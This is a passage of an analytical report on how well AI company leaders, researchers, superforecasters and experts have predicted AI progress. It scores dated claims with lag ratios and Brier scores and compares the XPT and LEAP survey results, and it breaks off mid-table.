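Few of the scored forecasts came from people working on the technology. Kahn and Wiener were futurists, and the military forecasts came mostly from analysts and officers. The Armstrong and Sotala collection does separate AI experts from others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how far off AI was.

NASA's forecasters are the clearest insiders whose predictions have been checked in bulk. Mullins's sample includes two NASA reports from the 1970s. Of their 65 forecasts, 34 (52%) succeeded, compared with 32% of the other forecasts in the sample, most of which were about other subjects. NASA had some advantages, though. It helped decide which space systems were built, and the analysts had to interpret most of the forecasts in its more successful report fairly freely.

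NASA's record is consistent with Tichy's finding, because insiders can be more hopeful than their less specialised colleagues and still be more accurate. Together, the samples give some reason to discount a company specialist's date more than an academic's, but they don't show that either is less accurate than an outsider's. None of them separates out the dates that company leaders announce to customers and investors, which are the kind of forecast AI companies are now making.

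## What AI company leaders and lab researchers predicted, and what happened

Some of the dates that AI lab leaders and researchers predicted have now passed, but nobody has used a neutral rule to collect their predictions. The LessWrong forum user jessicata, who grades AI predictions there each year, warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 in the latest round, eight overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it and one was partly right. The only fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic.

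Insiders make claims about what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how it affects jobs and the economy. These claims are worth separating because, with self-driving cars for example, the first driverless ride came years before any public service.

### What models can do

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". He had already renewed the forecast by the time the deadline passed at the end of 2025, much as he did with his forecasts about cars. AI Forecast Ledger marks the original claim as missed, and jessicata calls it mostly false but adds that AI's abilities are so uneven that the claim is hard to judge. The lag ratio is now at least 1.5.

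In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. No model solved one that year, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. But AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so he was less than a year too early about AI in general. Most people would have guessed decades.

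Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in July 2025 that we would probably see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". He didn't say what would count as one. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same month, but contest problems have known solutions, so a better test is whether AI can solve problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. OpenAI has published results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If this release counts, Schmidt's prediction was about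 three months too early, a lag ratio of 1.2.

OpenAI itself had expected much less. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, it predicted that AI would be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026, and said it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In mathematics, the significant discoveries came about 11 months after the forecast, and the start of 2028 was 26 months after it, so the lag ratio is about 0.4. The forecast shows that an AI company can publish a cautious date, and it isn't necessarily a bad one, since events should usually happen before a date that a forecaster is pretty confident about.

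Paul Christiano, who had earlier led a safety team at OpenAI, also expected too little progress. He bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger credits the forecast to Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI and doesn't work at a company that builds it.

Some claims are too loosely worded to score. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, seemed likely to arrive that year. jessicata marks this as likely false because there was no strong sign of it. But a system could have the capability without anyone using it, so a year without a disaster doesn't show that the prediction was wrong.

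Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". Models can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But OpenAI's figures for its own research work show agents failing at most tasks of that length when nobody intervenes. He was right that models could sometimes do such work, but too early if he meant they would do it reliably.

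### OpenAI's research intern

Whether an AI does a task dependably or only sometimes also matters for the clearest success that a lab has announced. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI head Sam Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the first deadline, which would give a lag ratio of almost exactly 1.

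OpenAI explained that by an intern it meant a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, allows a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help:

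| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Neither row reaches the few days in OpenAI's definition. In October, success was about a quarter lower for tasks that were twice as long. If it kept falling at that rate, agents would finish about

35% × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 20%

of tasks that take a person two to four working days. This is only a rough guide, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may also have got better at choosing, so the improvement since March doesn't come only from better models. The type of task matters as well as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

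The claim would fail without the words "under human direction." In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, but human interns need help too. A scorer can fairly mark the goal as met, though OpenAI chose the definition, did the measuring, and didn't say how often an intern has to succeed.

The second deadline is harder to meet, and it hasn't passed yet. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgment about research and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A system with good ideas of its own would be closer to the researcher Altman promised for 2028.

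### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger and jessicata both record the 90 percent prediction as wrong.

He didn't say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research assumes he meant Anthropic's, which it considers a charitable reading, and still doubts that the claim was true seven months later. A commenter on jessicata's list wasn't sure this reading is so charitable, because companies that write a lot of routine software might rely on AI more than a company doing something new.

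Anthropic's own code at least comes with figures:

- Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged.
- In September 2026 it wrote more than 90% of code contributions. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) takes this figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

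Anthropic therefore passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, not within six. The lag ratio is between 2.3 and 3, and the error was at most a year. In March 2025, the share had only recently been in single digits, and a forecaster who expected AI to take ten years to reach 90% would have been much further off than Amodei. His second claim, about AI writing essentially all code within 12 months, has a lag ratio of at least 1.5, since Claude's share was still described only as more than 90% in September 2026.

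Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. A year or two is a wide margin for a six-month forecast.

The 90% also reveals less about programmers' jobs than it seems to. If people write *H* lines and AI writes *A*, then

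AI's share = *A* ÷ (*A* + *H*).

The share reaches 90% when *A* is nine times *H*, so a company could fulfil Amodei's forecast without replacing any human coding. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that the average volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If each engineer had written as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would have been 44 ÷ 45, or 98%.

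The amount of code engineers produce is a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic had estimated that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either output multiplied again over the summer, or the two figures measure different things.

### Agents at work and radiologists

Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute, and a few agents would be enough to count as "the first." AI Forecast Ledger still counts it as a miss, which is reasonable if one takes the claim about companies' output seriously. According to LEAP survey figures quoted by jessicata, people were using AI in only about 2% of working hours.

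*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, which can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI. The number of active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. On a loose reading, Altman's forecast came true about six months late. But nearly everyone at OpenAI was using Codex by then, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven, so someone who works there could easily overestimate how quickly other companies would follow.

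The best-known claim about jobs came in 2016 from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who was then working part-time at Google. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed in the same talk that it might take ten. The number of American radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage of them.

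AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton by whether AI had displaced radiologists by 2021. His advice was clearly bad on that test, and the ten years he allowed himself have also passed. But he based the advice on a prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists. That prediction hasn't been clearly settled, and we can't judge it by counting radiologists. A hospital might still want more of them if software read scans better than they do, because somebody has to talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for mistakes.

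### Where the misses fall

Ten of these claims have now come due. The table lists them by the date on which each person or company made them:

| Claim | About | Deadline | Outcome | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Jobs | 2021 | Missed | at least 2 |
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single human | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed | at least 1.5 |
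| McLaughlin, 2024: a Millennium Prize problem, 60% likely | Capability | End of 2025 | Missed | under 2 |
| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce | Use | End of 2025 | Missed | about 1.5, read loosely |
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code | Use | September 2025 | Missed | 2.3 to 3 at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: essentially all code | Use | March 2026 | Missed | at least 1.5 at Anthropic |
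| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | Capability | July 2026 | Narrowly missed | 1.2 |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025: a full day's work alone | Capability | Mid-2026 | Met on some tasks | about 1 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | Capability | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition | 1 |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" | Capability | End of 2026 | Exceeded | below 1 |

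Counting Schrittwieser's claim as met, three of the six claims about capability came true on time, but none of the four about use and jobs did. We would expect this if insiders understand their models better than they understand customers and employers. But with only ten claims, the difference could be chance. If the seven misses had fallen at random among the ten, the four claims about use and jobs would all have missed about one time in six. Two of those four also come from the same remark by Amodei. Only Hinton's is mainly about jobs, so we can't tell from the table whether forecasts about the economy do worse than forecasts about use.

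The date of a claim predicts whether it came true better than its subject does. All seven claims made by July 2025 missed their deadlines, and all three made after that month met them. A split that clean would arise by chance one time in 120, but a search for patterns in ten hand-picked claims is likely to find one. At least two things could explain the split. AI improved faster in 2026 than before, which would make recent forecasts come true sooner. The later claims were also more modest, since making a very small discovery is much easier than being smarter than everyone alive. The table leaves out the more ambitious claims from late 2025 because only those with short deadlines could have come due by now.

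### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a much more detailed forecast. A team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 as a story about how AI might develop over the following years, with specific predictions. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the team estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

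If events run at a constant fraction *s* of the predicted speed, everything takes 1/*s* times as long as predicted:

lag ratio = 1 ÷ *s*

A speed of 70% to 90% therefore means a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, which is better than most of the forecasts about self-driving cars or fusion. However, the team graded its own predictions, and it drops them from the comparison once they are old. The ratio also covers only the first year or so of the forecast, while the most dramatic predictions are about later, when AI is supposed to take over AI research.

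The errors mostly fit the pattern in the table. The team considers its section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. By its own measures, it was most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, though it wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure that. It also expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign this has happened. But the team also got one important technical estimate wrong from the start. It now thinks AI was speeding up software research less in early 2025 than it believed at the time.

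The story's dates also differed slightly from the team's best guesses. In the story, a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes a top company's best engineer at any coding task, arrives in 2027. The team's rough median was 2028, according to jessicata. Eli Lifland, a co-author, didn't fully trust the model behind the forecast and expected a superhuman coder in 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's date of December 2028.

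The team's current method shows how sensitive these dates are. It estimates the speed-up *u* that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies, assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, and works out when *u* will be about 20. Kokotajlo thinks that at that point a company would sooner lose its human engineers than its AI ones. With his doubling time of five months,

months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (*u* − 1)).

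He put the speed-up at 2, which gives 21 months, or roughly spring 2028. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Even so, starting from 1.2 instead of 2 gives 33 months, a year later. The full model is more complicated and predicts faster progress near the end.

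### The claims still open

Most of what company leaders and researchers have said about human-level AI hasn't come due:

| Claim | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2025: AI "smarter than any human at anything", "next year for sure" | End of 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, 2025: AI that can act "over infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI systems" | Early 2027 |
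| Brundage, 2025: something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" | End of 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | January 2028 |
| Altman, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic, 2025: AI able to automate "any white-collar job" | 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind: 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Altman, January 2025: AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 |

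The deadlines for Musk's and Suleyman's predictions are less than four weeks away. As worded, Musk's would be wrong if anyone still did better than AI at even one task, and OpenAI's agents fail at three quarters of one kind of programming task when they work without human help. AI also succeeds less often as tasks get longer, which is evidence against Suleyman's prediction.

Anthropic made its forecast in a submission to the American government. The submission listed Nobel-level intellect and long unsupervised work, as in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, along with using any software a person uses at a desk and interacting with the physical world. One reader of jessicata's list points out that Nobel-level discoveries take years, so the Nobel comparison isn't a promise of them, even though it sounds like one. Amodei's January 2026 essay put the early end of his range at one to two years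 away. Two years would be up to a year later than his company's forecast.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is unusual in having kept the same date for many years. In 2025 he said his forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". Altman's "probably" is a slightly stronger claim than even odds. Douglas was talking about what models could do, although his claim sounds like one about jobs. If most offices still employ people in 2028, he could fairly say he hadn't predicted otherwise, whereas Hinton could not say that of his own prediction.

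These nine claims depend heavily on the same few developments, so most of them will probably come true or fail together.

Anthropic makes the newest claim of this kind in its prospectus, which says the company could imminently reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It bases this on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not present ones. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. Claude produced some of the ratings used for this estimate.

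METR examined part of this claim from outside and found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic warns investors that its measurements arrive late, so it may notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

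## Generalist forecasters and AI experts compared on the same questions

Even when experts predict breakthroughs later than they happen, generalists may do no better. To compare the two groups, researchers have to ask both the same questions at the same time, and several have done this for AI since 2021. The experts in these studies are mostly researchers and policy specialists in the wider field, and few run AI companies, so the results are better evidence of how reliable a typical AI expert is than of how reliable Hassabis or Amodei is.

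### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they argued about the questions and could change their answers. Next, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and after more argument everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

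The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for well-argued written explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to judge the most distant forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard about distant questions, though it may also reward conventional answers.

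One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests:

- convince judges that it was human in a two-hour conversation designed to catch it out;
- answer questions competently across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that companies set in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

| Group | People who answered | Median year | 90% range |
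|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 or 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

The superforecasters thus expected a wait of 38 years and the experts 24. Adjusting the experts' date to match the superforecasters' would mean adding 14 years or multiplying the wait by 1.6. But there were only nine AI experts, and the ranges mostly overlap.

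Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts materially changed the other group's views. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters' growing agreement isn't strong evidence that they were right, since they had spent months reading one another's arguments.

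The AI experts' answers also depended heavily on the wording. After the tournament, they gave only a 20% chance that AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070, and the superforecasters gave 13%. Both groups were far more sceptical about AI meeting this stricter definition than the leaders of AI companies are now.

### Past hype as a reason for later dates

The teams' written reasons confirm that past disappointments influenced the later dates. Hadshar also quotes a team that contrasted the impressive models of 2021 and 2022 with about 75 years of "many optimistic predictions" that had not allowed for the difficulties. Two teams mentioned Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who had also expected advanced nanotechnology by 2025. One of them cited Wikipedia's lists of old AI predictions and of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. It admitted that forecasts aren't always too optimistic, but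 it still drew its base rate from well-known predictions rather than a neutrally chosen sample.

A superforecaster who took part recalled that many colleagues suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The superforecaster disagreed, but couldn't get them to examine the evidence closely enough to see why. The experts may not have helped much, because the superforecaster noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

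Past hype was only one of the reasons, and nobody can say how many of the 14 years it accounts for. Some teams thought that making models larger would stop working and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. Others pointed out that one system had to pass all four tests, and developers might not bother to teach it an old Atari game.

The teams also had evidence against a discount. One team wrote that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected. The superforecasters seem to have given more weight to decades of failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive than to the few years in which AI had reached narrower milestones earlier than forecast.

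### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* gives results for four questions about AI, three of which concern scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

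| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, but the superforecasters were further off every time. The Brier score makes the gap on the Olympiad look small, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, because both had said it probably wouldn't happen. A better way to compare two forecasters is the likelihood ratio:

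likelihood ratio = probability the experts gave to the outcome ÷ probability the superforecasters gave to it

For the Olympiad, this ratio is 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7. Someone who initially trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally should favour the experts' view by nearly four to one after that result alone. The other three ratios are between 2.2 and 3.5. The four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying the ratios to get 65 overstates the evidence. Its true weight is much closer to 4 than to 65.

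The experts did worse on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In all six cases, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. A general habit of expecting slow change would produce the superforecasters' results on both subjects, even without special insight into either. That habit is useful for most questions, but less useful for predicting which technology will advance quickly.

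Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit questions about unlikely events or things that change slowly, and many of the questions were of this kind.

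Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. A company leader's prediction, such as Amodei's date, is one person's forecast, so we would expect it to be less accurate than a group's median, even if he knows as much as any of its members.

Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers also guessed too low, but they had corrected much of their error by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate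 progress.

Other generalists have done better. In Steinhardt's experiment, his own forecasts and those of Metaculus users were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities best matched the outcomes. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so people who follow AI closely may be more likely to answer its AI questions. If so, the superforecasters did worse more because they hadn't kept up with AI than because they were generalists.

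### Superforecasters and experts in 2026

Four years after the tournament, the two groups nearly agree on when AGI will arrive. The eighth wave of LEAP, the repeated survey that began in 2025, included a question about AGI and ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. That three-year gap is very small compared with the uncertainty of a typical expert, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

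Headlines could easily misreport these dates. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote mentions a different standard, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

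The survey first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. It then asked for the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance by 2050:

chance by 2050 ≈ 80% × 50% = 40%

The same calculation for the experts gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so their forecast reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median panellist on one question may not be the median panellist on the other.

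The question is also about whether the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which may differ from whether it has. A panellist who accepted OpenAI's announcement in September could still expect the others to take ten years to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had a related problem. Readers criticised how it reported an earlier question about what panellists would say in future, and the institute corrected the reporting.

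The dates of 2047 and 2060 come from different people answering different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show how much superforecasters have changed their views. LEAP did ask the same people twice where AI would stand by 2040 on a scale of technologies' impact, on which credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more.

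The superforecasters also predicted faster progress than the experts on a more concrete question. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before AI's success rate falls below a given level. The superforecasters' median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Both the superforecasters and the experts expected the task length at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still running.

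Generalists can evidently change their minds when the evidence changes, and the 2060 date is an outdated forecast from before ChatGPT came out. Even so, both LEAP medians are nearly 20 years later than the dates Hassabis gives. In 2026, the large disagreement about the date of AGI is between company leaders and everyone else on these panels, including most AI experts.

LEAP's next two waves concentrated on other subjects. The ninth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The tenth, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits. The 2047 and 2050 dates therefore predate the faster progress that Amodei reported in the summer and the mathematical results of the autumn.

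### Adding company leaders to the comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares all these groups over about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public expected the least, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly the only group that expected too much, and they overestimated only slightly. Todd says a listener would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, a lag ratio of 1 to 3.

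Some of his examples involve LEAP's forecasts:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They were already earning $100 billion a year in July.
- Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more hopeful than most of the panel. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

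Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to add where he should have multiplied. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of improvement would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

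His comparison is useful but informal. He is a member of the LEAP panel and was grading himself along with everyone else, and some of the statements he graded were never meant as forecasts. He also fitted his rule about company leaders after the event. Over 18 months, he couldn't have seen a six-month promise take three years. Any such promise would still be unresolved, so the upper end of his range is the highest he could have observed. The rule doesn't show whether a leader's promise of AGI in three years will take three years or nine.

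Generalists didn't underestimate everything. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

### Enthusiasts and published researchers

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where several AI-related measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results. Nearly three quarters of respondents claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. If people predict early AGI because they generally overestimate AI, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

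| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

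Of the seven forecasts, only those for SWE-bench and public concern were clearly too high. The worst underestimate was for revenue. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters had an easier task than those in the XPT, since they looked one year ahead instead of almost three and had already seen ChatGPT. Those who expected AGI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The forecasters' overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that AGI will come by 2030.

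Researchers in the wider field made a far larger error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Either date gives a lag ratio below 0.07, almost as low as the ratio for Wilbur Wright's prediction of 50 years. Todd did little better. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86.

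As with the solar experts' forecasts, moving this date later would have made it less accurate. Working in AI was evidently not enough to predict this. Some people closer to the leading companies expected it much sooner, which suggests that what insiders can see matters more than their field.

### Whether these scores say anything about AGI

A defender of the generalists can reply that benchmark scores aren't breakthroughs, because benchmarks consist of tidy problems with quick, clear feedback, unlike real jobs. Self-driving cars are a good precedent for this argument, since they performed well in demonstrations long before they could handle rare situations. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, where a high score doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. It also reports that people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late sometimes agree about future benchmark scores but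 disagree about what those scores mean.

The reply works better for the XPT's forecast of 2060 than for LEAP's forecast of 2047. The XPT's date was for a system that passes four tests, two of which, answering questions across many fields and solving programming problems, closely resemble benchmarks. Underestimates of benchmark progress are therefore direct evidence that 2060 was too late. They are weaker evidence against 2047, because LEAP's definition covers nearly everything professionals do at a desk.

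The reply has also become somewhat less convincing since 2025. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Revenue, which isn't a test score, also grew faster than nearly everyone expected. But GDP and employment have so far been much as the sceptics predicted.

A second objection comes from the XPT's own results. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risks to humanity, so identifying the most accurate participants doesn't settle who is right about those risks. But this finding concerns the chance of catastrophe, not the date of AGI, and someone could expect AGI soon and think it safe. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about energy and weapons, and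 being right about hydrogen may be weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

The questions were partly responsible. Morris, writing with the institute, points out that the experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions, although they disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. If both groups give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome provides no evidence for one group over the other.

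The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave a median of 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

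## What the cases share, and how large a discount they support

A generalist who discounts insiders' predicted dates for AGI needs to know why earlier insiders were wrong, because those errors justify a discount now only if their causes still apply. The table compares the main cases. "At least" means the event still hasn't happened.

| Case | Typical horizon | Lag ratio | Progress measured? | Definition held? | Did speakers gain from an early date? |
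|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's founders | 10 to 30 years | 4 for chess, at least 2 to 4 for human-level AI | No | No | Possibly |
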